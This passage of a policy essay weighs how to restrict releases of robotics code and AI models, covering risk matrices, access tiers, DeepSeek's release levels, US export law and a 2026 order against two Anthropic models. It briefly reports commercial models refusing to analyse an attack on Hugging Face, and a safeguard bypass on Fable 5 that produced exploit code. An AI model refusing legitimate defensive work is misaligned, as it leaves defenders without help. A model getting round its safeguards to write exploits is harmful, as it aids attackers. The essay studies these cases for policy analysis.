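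A mature, well-documented controller for a drone swarm is an easier case. It runs on cheap machines that anyone can buy, so misuse is likely (3), and many drones could hurt many people at once (3). The score of 9 is high on either reading. If the researchers publish only a paper with simulation results, an attacker has to write and test the software, so the likelihood falls to perhaps 2. The score is then 6, which is in both the medium and high bands in the caption. To get clearly out of the high band, the researchers would also have to reduce the possible harm to 2, perhaps by releasing a version that controls only a few small indoor robots. The score would then be 4, which is medium on either reading.

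A matrix like this is crude. Multiplication gives an unlikely disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score of 3. The matrix also leaves out marginal risk. If equally good swarm software is already free to download, withholding another copy would prevent little, yet the score would still be 9. An assessor should therefore also apply the marginal-risk test by Kapoor and colleagues.

Once the researchers have rated the risk, Righetti and Boulanin would have them weigh it against the benefits to science and society. Companies, academics, users and possible victims will weigh these differently, so the two recommend involving a range of people and publishing the reasoning. The researchers can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or transfer it by alerting colleagues or the government.

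### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

The two researchers propose a roadmap with four parts to make such assessments normal practice: education, incentives, moderation of high-risk material, and red lines.

One proposal is to teach about misuse and cybersecurity within core robotics courses, for example when students design a system for a particular use, because students often see separate ethics classes as unrelated to engineering. Many teachers would need training first, but a university can start without waiting for a national or international agreement.

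Funders could require a risk assessment, professional societies could supply checklists, and journals could review the assessment along with the rest of a paper. Awards for good assessments would be the easiest incentive to introduce. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already has a checklist, which includes a question about whether authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "N/A" if their work poses no such risk. The question's examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so a roboticist could easily pass over it.

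For much robotics work, "N/A" would be a fair answer on the checklist. In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps a robot arm follow multi-step instructions, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, and have published the code. The arm's success rate rose from 40 to 60 percent, which is of little use to an attacker. Developers of a drone swarm would be wrong to give the same answer, but the checklist gives them no scale for judging the risk.

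Moderation is the most contentious part. Righetti and Boulanin suggest screening papers before publication and limiting access to some repositories to users who prove their identity and state what they want the code for. A body such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society could define the risk categories, as biologists define biosafety levels for laboratories. Low-risk work would face no extra requirements, medium-risk work would face some, and high-risk work would need further safeguards. Mainstream journals and repositories would refuse work in the "unacceptable" category. The community would also keep a record of real cases of misuse.

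The last part is a set of red lines, meaning uses that the field agrees to rule out. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other organisations have signed an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots, but Righetti and Boulanin consider such efforts too narrow. Individual labs could begin with their own terms of use, although these may not be binding. Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-regulation may not be enough to hold violators to account, but it can apply in every country at once.

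The record of misuse would take few resources and may be the most valuable proposal, because the likelihood scores in a risk matrix are now little better than guesses. Education helps researchers who haven't thought about misuse, but it doesn't stop people who intend harm. Moderation is the only one of the four parts that directly changes who can get the code.

### What a publisher can see and revoke

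How much control a publisher keeps depends on where the model runs and who holds the files.

| Access | What the user gets | What the publisher sees | What the publisher can take back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted use | Answers from a model on the publisher's servers | The account, its requests and the answers | Access, at any time |
| Vetted users | Hosted use with fewer restrictions | The same, plus a checked identity and a stated purpose | Access, for one user or all |
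| Gated download | The files, after approval | Who downloaded them and when | Future downloads and updates |
| Staged release | Some parts or versions now, others later | Public reports of how people use the early parts | Only what is still unreleased |
| Free download | The files, immediately | Little more than a download count | The original page, but not the copies |

With hosted use, the user sends a request to the publisher's server. A filter can check the request before the model answers, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. The publisher can also keep logs and close accounts. All of these controls can fail, because people open accounts under false names and can split a forbidden job into innocent-looking requests.

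Hosting works for a robot model that plans a task every few seconds, but it is a poor fit for a walking policy like ETH Zurich's, which sets new joint targets fifty times a second. Each exchange with a distant server would have to finish within 20 milliseconds, and a dropped connection could make the robot fall. Such policies have to run on the robot itself, so for much of robotics, publishers can't use hosting, the form of access that gives them the most control.

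The publisher can also vet users, confirming who they are and why they need the model before relaxing the filters for their accounts. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for defenders, which admitted Hugging Face after the July breach, works this way. If a user breaks the rules, the publisher can withdraw the privilege the same day.

In a gated download, an applicant gives a name and a purpose and accepts the terms, and the server sends the files only to approved accounts. After that, the publisher can't see what happens to the files. It can refuse updates or sue, but it can't delete the copy. Withholding updates penalizes someone who relies on a robot library that changes every month much more than someone who has a finished language model.

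Staged release is a timetable that a publisher can combine with any of the other arrangements. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse during that time. However, a small model may not be capable enough to interest criminals, so a few months without observed misuse are weak evidence that the full version will not be misused.

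Publishers can also change what they release. Righetti and Boulanin mention removing problematic details from a paper, as researchers did when they wrote about the misuse of AI for drug discovery. Other options are to publish a version with fewer functions or to add geofencing, which stops a machine from operating in certain places. Geofencing works best in a locked product, since someone with the source code can usually remove it.

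### A similar proposal for large AI models

*Beyond the binary*, a July 2025 report by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies the same approach to the most capable open-weight models. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, the developer could offer verified downloads to credentialed researchers and let other users experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. If no arrangement makes a model safe, the developer would not release it, even if that means most of the world never gets to use it.

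The two proposals differ mainly in who has to prove what. Righetti and Boulanin start from openness and look for releases dangerous enough to need an exception. The Centre for Future Generations wants developers of advanced models to show, before releasing the weights, credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It would have national AI safety institutes set thresholds and test methods, and it recommends safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. This much proof would be excessive for a robot's walking policy. It is easier to justify for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm would be far larger and a developer with the money to train such a model can also pay for the tests.

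The think tank cites dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to genetic and health data, as precedents for verified downloads. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because thousands of people would like a free copy of a leading AI model, far more than the few strangers who have any use for stolen medical records.

### Why a download gate is fragile

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied and agreed to non-commercial terms. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then get them without applying, and Meta could not recall the copies. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for open download.

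Simple arithmetic shows why this was likely to happen. If each of *n* approved users has a probability *p* of leaking the files, and they act independently, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one user in a thousand would leak the files. The chance of a leak is 2 percent with 20 approved users, about 10 percent with 100, 63 percent with 1,000, and over 99 percent with 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but any small risk per person adds up in the same way. A gated download can protect files shared with a few dozen people, but with thousands of users it is closer to a slow public release.

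Supporters of tiers can accept all this and still oppose releasing the weights of the most dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, so that they could use its hacking skills to secure their own software. They send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. A dishonest member could misuse its access or pass on what it learned, but to post the model on a message board it would have to steal the weights, as an outsider would.

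Restricting access also gives defenders time to prepare. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had a head start of roughly two months, which is long enough to fix many software flaws.

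Restricting access can be useful even if open models will catch up, but its value depends on what defenders can do before a free equivalent appears. Researchers are also trying to train models that resist tampering, which would make downloadable models safer if it worked.

### DeepSeek's three levels

Restrictions delay access to a capability for less time when a competitor publishes a similar model straight away. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations gave DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, and within months DeepSeek's free R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for that risk.

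DeepSeek has since adopted tiers of its own. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of a policy that may keep its most capable models from download. 刘 (Liu, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy, with stricter review for opening its strongest models"), sets out the three levels:

| Level | How capable the model is | Condition for publishing the weights |
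| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the relevant safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models with controlled access | Further analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models with controlled access | The same approval, plus documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

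DeepSeek assigns separate risk levels for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with unremarkable overall scores could therefore still reach L3 for cyberattacks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek publishes AI systemic-risk policy and sets red lines for opening high-risk models").

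The company assesses downloads and hosted services separately. The filters on its servers do not come with the weights, so it tests every model intended for download without those filters. This rule is sound and follows from what the access table shows about control after a download. The policy also considers a model's inclinations, because a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so. The distinction between ability and inclination is more useful for a hosted model. Anyone with the weights can try to change a model's inclinations by fine-tuning it, so a publisher should focus more on what the model can do.

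A model's level can also change when competitors release new models. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although its hacking ability hasn't changed. The same rising baseline affected OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss. The safety assessments at L1 could still stop a dangerous release if they use fixed limits.

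L3 will matter little as long as DeepSeek trails the best closed models. If the company caught up in even one dangerous area, a free download could give everyone an ability that other developers had kept behind controls.

### Honest users and the people who judge them

Restricting access takes up the time of people who mean no harm. If ETH Zurich had spent fifteen minutes vetting one applicant for each of legged_gym's 383 recorded forks, it would have used about 96 hours, more than two working weeks, on a free project. Many applicants would have given up or used someone else's code. Hugging Face had a more serious version of this problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its network.

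The best reply is to restrict very little. Under Righetti and Boulanin's categories, legged_gym would probably need few checks or none. Publishers can do any necessary checks in advance, as when defenders join a trusted-access programme before anyone attacks them. The Centre for Future Generations expects developers to pay for these systems as a cost of releasing powerful models. A large company can afford that, but a doctoral student with a popular repository can't, so universities or code hosts have a reason to provide a shared system.

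Righetti and Boulanin point to gene synthesis, where companies that make DNA to order already check customers' identities and intended uses. Those companies can check each order before shipping it, whereas a code repository checks a user once, and that user can then share perfect copies for free. In robotics, selling the machines is a closer parallel to gene synthesis, because a manufacturer can check each buyer, and buyers can't copy a robot the way they can copy a file.

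Someone also has to decide who counts as trustworthy. An employee of a well-known university can easily prove a connection to research, while the independent developer who trained a G1 humanoid on a gaming graphics card may have no institution to vouch for them. Military users are harder still to classify, since a defence ministry trusted by one country may be a threat to another. Righetti and Boulanin also fear that labs, companies or governments could use safety as an excuse to close off their research. To prevent this, they want the robotics community as a whole to write clear rules.

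Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would make decisions about access fairer, though not neutral. Judges from outside the organisation would also make them fairer. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Some of the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish therefore work on the teams that build and sell it. Liu says it remains to be seen whether companies will keep voluntary safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests.

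## The case for government restriction and its legal limits

DeepSeek can rewrite or drop its risk policy at any time, and so can any other company with voluntary limits. Some people therefore want governments to decide which code and models anyone may publish. They are mostly concerned with powerful language models, but the main relevant US law also applies to robot software.

### The security argument

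People who publish a system rarely have to compensate those it harms. A lab that releases a robot's walking policy or a language model gains citations, job applicants and customers, while the victims of misuse may be strangers on another continent. Economists call such uncompensated harm an externality. A publisher who weighs only its own gains and losses will publish too much, and the usual remedy is a law. Courts could in principle make publishers pay damages afterwards, but a victim would first have to show which copy did the harm and who changed it.

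Voluntary limits bind only those who accept them, and a single publisher who rejects them can give everyone the files. Suppose ten companies each build an equally dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and one release is enough to undo most of the benefit of the others' caution. A government can hold all ten to the same test if all ten are in its territory.

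A state can also refuse to sell weapons to a hostile army or an armed group, but a public repository is open to both. Lopez Conte (2026) writes in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors is a growing risk and that policy has yet to catch up. Armed groups deserve this attention because, unlike large states, they often couldn't build such systems themselves.

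Governments also have information that publishers lack. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group is trying to build a particular weapon, and a doctoral student uploading drone code does not.

The case for restriction is strong for a model that could help kill thousands of people and has no free equivalent, but weak for legged_gym, where the possible harm is smaller and copies are widespread. Officials have skewed incentives too, because people will blame them for an attack that a release made possible but not for a useful tool that no one built.

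### What US law counts as an export

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval before publishing a model. The closest equivalent is export control under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Whether the EAR restrict a piece of software depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Do the regulations cover the item at all?** Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with US content. Published software is an exception, and so is software that results from fundamental research. The owner of an excepted item has no obligations under the EAR.
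2. **Is there an export?** The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* includes any shipment or transmission out of the country. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a "deemed export". Object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, doesn't count as a deemed export.
3. **Has anyone released the technology?** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* requires an inspection that reveals the technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it.
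4. **Does this export need a licence?** Many don't. The answer depends on the type of item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and anything it covers but doesn't list goes into a catch-all class called EAR99, which people can usually export without a licence.

The exception for published software matters most to people who run public repositories. The US rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, counts software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website. The Linux Foundation relies on the same provision in its guidance. European export lists have a similar exception for software in the public domain.

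The table applies these rules to an American robotics lab.

| What the lab does | How the EAR treat it |
| --- | --- |
| Emails unpublished source code to an engineer in Hangzhou | An export, which may need a licence |
| Shows the code to a foreign colleague in its own building | A deemed export, unless the code comes from fundamental research |
| Posts the code on a public page for anyone to copy | Published, so outside the regulations |
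| Offers the files to approved applicants, who must not pass them on | Probably not published, so still inside the regulations |
| Lets foreigners send requests to a model on its own servers | In dispute since June 2026 |

Under the rule in the fourth row, a lab that vets its users and forbids them to share the files may need export licences, while a lab that makes the same files public does not. The rule dates from a time when publishing mostly meant papers and books, and it protects free discussion well. But it gives publishers a legal reason to avoid the access tiers that Righetti and Boulanin recommend.

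Publication usually frees material from government control, but the government can make exceptions. Certain encryption software stays controlled after publication, as do files that someone can load straight into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun. The gun rule resembles Righetti and Boulanin's idea of "misuse-ready" work, because it covers finished files rather than general knowledge about guns. One could imagine a similar rule for robots, but it would be harder to write because a file that makes a robot walk has many uses, while a file that produces a gun frame has one obvious purpose.

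### How the rules treat model weights

Model weights briefly had their own entry on the control list. In January 2025, under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the control left out open-weight models because nobody can contain them after publication.

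The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The control list therefore no longer has a special entry for weights, open or closed. An American company's unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, as nearly all American items are, and BIS can require an export licence for them by letter. Published weights fall outside the regulations if their own licence lets people redistribute them, as the MIT licence does.

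### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day.

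Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston has an American address. The order took effect immediately, so the company turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said they were already known.

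Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the exploit task to eight other models and that all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. By the marginal-risk test, Fable 5 therefore added little risk in this instance. Anthropic has the most to gain from this result, but it is a specific claim that other researchers can check.

### Was using the model an export?

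The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and immediately, that it needs a licence. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet it restricted foreigners from every country and named no military-intelligence use. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

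The harder question was whether Anthropic had exported anything, since people who use a hosted model never receive its weights. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

The Commerce Department could respond that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can extract its abilities by distillation. This is a serious argument about risk, and Anthropic has complained of such extraction. It is less convincing as a legal argument, because people can also work out source code from object code with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

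Rozenshtein suggests a different theory. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber tool might itself be technology. Anthropic would then clearly have released it to the user. This theory would support a control on dangerous answers, but the order covered the models as a whole.

*Harvard Law Review* also suggests that the exception for published software might protect Anthropic. The company never published the model itself, but the regulations list a subscription open to anyone who wants it as a form of publication. If using Fable 5 releases the model, as the government's theory requires, then Anthropic had arguably released it to the whole public, which would put it outside the regulations. The argument doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, and it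 could also fail if Anthropic's terms of service count as a restriction on passing the material on.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Three days later Commerce allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The dispute ended by agreement, which left the legal question open.

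Before the order ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about ways around their safeguards. The order therefore led to extra safety measures, but it is doubtful that they justified an 18-day worldwide shutdown if eight other models could do the same thing.

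Neither Anthropic nor Rozenshtein opposes government power over dangerous models. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process that Congress has written into law, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards for any licensing system. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a narrower bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. The bill would settle much of the dispute about hosted models but would not affect published weights, because they are not controlled technology.

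### The same order and a downloadable model

The day after Commerce sent its letter, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to an essay in Lawfare. American officials had just switched off a leading model worldwide within hours, but they had no comparable power over GLM-5.2, because Z.ai is a Chinese company, the licence lets anyone copy the files, and people who had downloaded them could keep running the model on their own machines.

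Z.ai's nationality is only part of the difference. If an American company had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a letter on 12 June could have made it take down the page. By then, people in many countries would have had ample time to copy the files, and the order could not have affected those copies. The company could have added the filter that settled the dispute only to its own hosted version.

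Export law thus most strongly affects companies that keep control of their models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI the same month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If officials use this power often and unpredictably, customers will have a good reason to switch to models that no one can turn off.

### Code, weights and free speech

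Congress could regulate publication directly, but American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a controlled export and required a licence to post it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over these rules after writing an encryption program called Snuffle.

In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority found Snuffle's source code expressive enough for First Amendment protection because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It also objected that the licensing system gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or quick court review. The court later withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein post the code before those judges ruled. The opinion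 therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely, according to Lawfare. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed the government to regulate what code does if the reason is substantial and the rule is no broader than necessary.

These cases give more protection to a robot training pipeline than to weights, because programmers can learn from reading a reward function but not from reading billions of numbers. Some lawyers still defend weights as speech. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and have a good claim to be "pure speech", which would subject any restriction to the strictest constitutional test. Even if that argument holds for a model trained on books and conversations, it does not apply to a control policy trained on simulated falls.

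*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that the status of weights is unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Even people who care only about security have reason to want these protections, because a court could strike down a system that lacks them. The objections in Bernstein's case suggest that the protections might be published standards, a deadline for each decision, and a quick appeal to a judge. The June order had none of these. It arrived as a confidential letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern.

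### Whether a ban could work

In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Much depends on whether the law forbids developers to publish weights, websites to host them, or businesses to use them. Each version would cover only some of the people involved.

A ban on publishing would work against large American developers, which have offices, staff and money that a court can reach. It would not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would shift global adoption of open AI towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build their own. A ban on hosting would reach Hugging Face and GitHub, but people could still share the files directly with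 one another, as they did with LLaMA in 2023. A ban on business use would stop honest companies but, as Amodei objected, would not stop criminals.

A milder law would require developers to check foreign users before giving them access. According to another essay in Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. Both criticisms are fair, since developers can't check the nationality of everyone who obtains an openly published file.

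Governments can instead control something scarcer than files. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where a few suppliers control something that many people need. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for large AI models, because few companies make them and training a single model takes thousands of chips.

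The rule that removed the entry for weights in November 2026 also tightened the controls on chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in foreign data centres that used American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An NVIDIA H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them.

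Running Llama 3.1 405B takes eight H100s, and the rule's threshold is 95 times as high. The rule can therefore slow a company that is training a new model or serving millions of customers, but it does not stop anyone from running a downloaded model. Over several years it might reduce the number of powerful open models that Chinese companies can produce, though it cannot affect those they have already released.

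Training a walking policy for the G1 humanoid takes four hours on a gaming graphics card, so chips are not a chokepoint for robot locomotion. A government that wanted to limit what people do with walking policies would have to control the robots instead.

### Controls on robots

The US government has begun to restrict robots, although for a different reason. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing mainly limits what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy, and doesn't stop a university or a hobbyist from ordering a robot dog.

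In July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates equipment that uses radio signals, went further and banned imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the ban also covers power inverters and Beijing accused the United States of protectionism.

Both measures are meant to protect Americans from Chinese machines. A networked robot with cameras could send pictures of a factory or a military base to someone abroad, or its maker could send it a harmful update. The measures address the fork risk of flaws entering the country but do little about capability spreading abroad, because an army or an armed group elsewhere can still buy the robots.

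Neither measure applies to code that is already public. An American who can't import a new Unitree humanoid can still download Unitree RL Gym, the company's demonstration data and its foundation models, and adapt them to a robot from another maker. The downloads include any flaws in the code. The ETH Zurich library that Unitree's training package is built on also remains available to everyone, including Unitree.

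An export control on robots, or a duty on sellers to check their buyers, would do more to keep capable machines away from dangerous users. Either measure would have to be international, since China makes many of the machines. Neither would cover home-built drones, whose parts are sold everywhere.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates publishers directly instead of treating publication as trade. Providers of general-purpose AI models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties.

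The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not its weights are open. Protection against theft makes little sense once anyone can download the weights, but the other duties can still influence the decision to publish them.

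The Act also covers people who modify a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few people will ever exceed that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, which puts the threshold at about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning every weight on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 2.4 × 10²⁰, about 50,000 times less than the threshold. The rule spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but computing is a poor measure of danger because a small change can affect a safeguard more than a large one.

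For robots, the purpose of a system matters more than its size. The Act generally exempts free and open-source AI systems, but not those with high-risk uses, which can include controlling a machine's safety. A company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army that adapts a published walking policy for its own robots therefore has no duties under it, although military use is one of the outcomes robotics researchers worry about most.

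### China's undecided position

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so decisions in Beijing affect what people everywhere can download. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, then turned to risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Some observers took his call for open source as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

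The Chinese government could stop companies from releasing weights. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, Webster infers that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. Officials also had reasons to welcome the releases. Open models attract investors and engineers to Chinese start-ups, spread Chinese technology around the world and undercut expensive American services. Other people can also run them on their own chips, which helps Chinese companies that can't buy enough.

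Webster finds it unlikely that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents, though foreign commentators often predict this. The state already checks identities and monitors the platforms on which anyone could reach a large audience. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more plausible trigger. In July, British and American government testers judged leading Chinese models to be significantly behind in hacking ability, which may help explain why Beijing had not yet intervened.

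If Chinese models catch up in hacking, Beijing will have the same security reasons to restrict them that Washington gave for its order in June. Some US officials have considered acting first, with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in response to alleged distillation of American ones. An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on Chinese open models a terrible idea but argues that open models should still meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. For models developed in China, only the Chinese government can enforce those requirements before the weights are public.

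## How much capability copied robotics work has supplied

Whether a lab should vet its users, or a government should restrict a release, depends partly on how much the release lets people do that they couldn't do otherwise. Robotics has two good test cases. Chinese companies built robot dogs on designs that American universities had published, and in June 2025 Ukraine used a free autopilot program to attack Russian bombers.

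### The research behind the robot dogs

Actuators, the motor units that turn a robot's joints, usually account for more than half the cost of a robot dog's parts. Many robots use a small, fast motor with a gearbox that trades speed for force, at ratios of up to 200 to 1. This suits a factory arm better than a leg, because the gearbox also makes the joint hard to push backwards. When a foot hits the ground, the impact has to turn the motor through the gears, and the motor resists according to this formula:

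inertia felt at the joint = inertia of the motor's rotor × (gear ratio)²

At a gear ratio of 6 to 1, the rotor is 36 times as hard to turn as it would be without gears. At 100 to 1 it is 10,000 times as hard, so the leg lands stiffly and the impact can break the gears. With a low ratio, the leg gives way like a human knee, and a computer can control how hard the foot pushes by adjusting the motor's current, but the motor has to be very strong for its weight.

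Sangbae Kim's laboratory at MIT published this approach in 2012 and used it in its Cheetah robots, with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. From 2010 to 2020 the US Army also funded the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance. Its members included MIT, the University of Pennsylvania, Boston Dynamics and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Martina reported for Reuters. In 2016 Gavin Kenneally and other Penn researchers in the alliance removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the robot's legs.

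The early Cheetahs performed very well, but their custom-made motors were expensive. Benjamin Katz, a master's student in Kim's laboratory, designed a cheap alternative. *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (Katz, 2018) describes it in detail. He started with a mass-produced motor for large hobby drones that cost $60 to $90, fitted a 6-to-1 gearbox inside it, and added a circuit board to control it. The finished actuator weighed 480 grams, and its parts cost about $300. Twelve of them drove a 9-kilogram robot dog, later named Mini Cheetah, that could do a backflip. All the hardware in the dog cost less than a single actuator of the larger Cheetah.

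The thesis includes the gears' part numbers, the bearing calculations, performance measurements, and links to the circuit designs and motor-control software. It does not link to the mechanical design files for the machined parts. Katz wrote that "very little is novel" about the work at a fundamental level, and he hoped that documenting it would help the approach spread.

### Copies on sale within a year

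Copies of the Mini Cheetah's actuator appeared within six months of Katz's thesis, and manufacturers began selling copies of the whole robot about six months later, according to his *Mini Cheetah Clone Teardown* (2022). Katz called this "a dream outcome", having joked early in the project that he would like to buy his own designs from China for less than they cost him to make.

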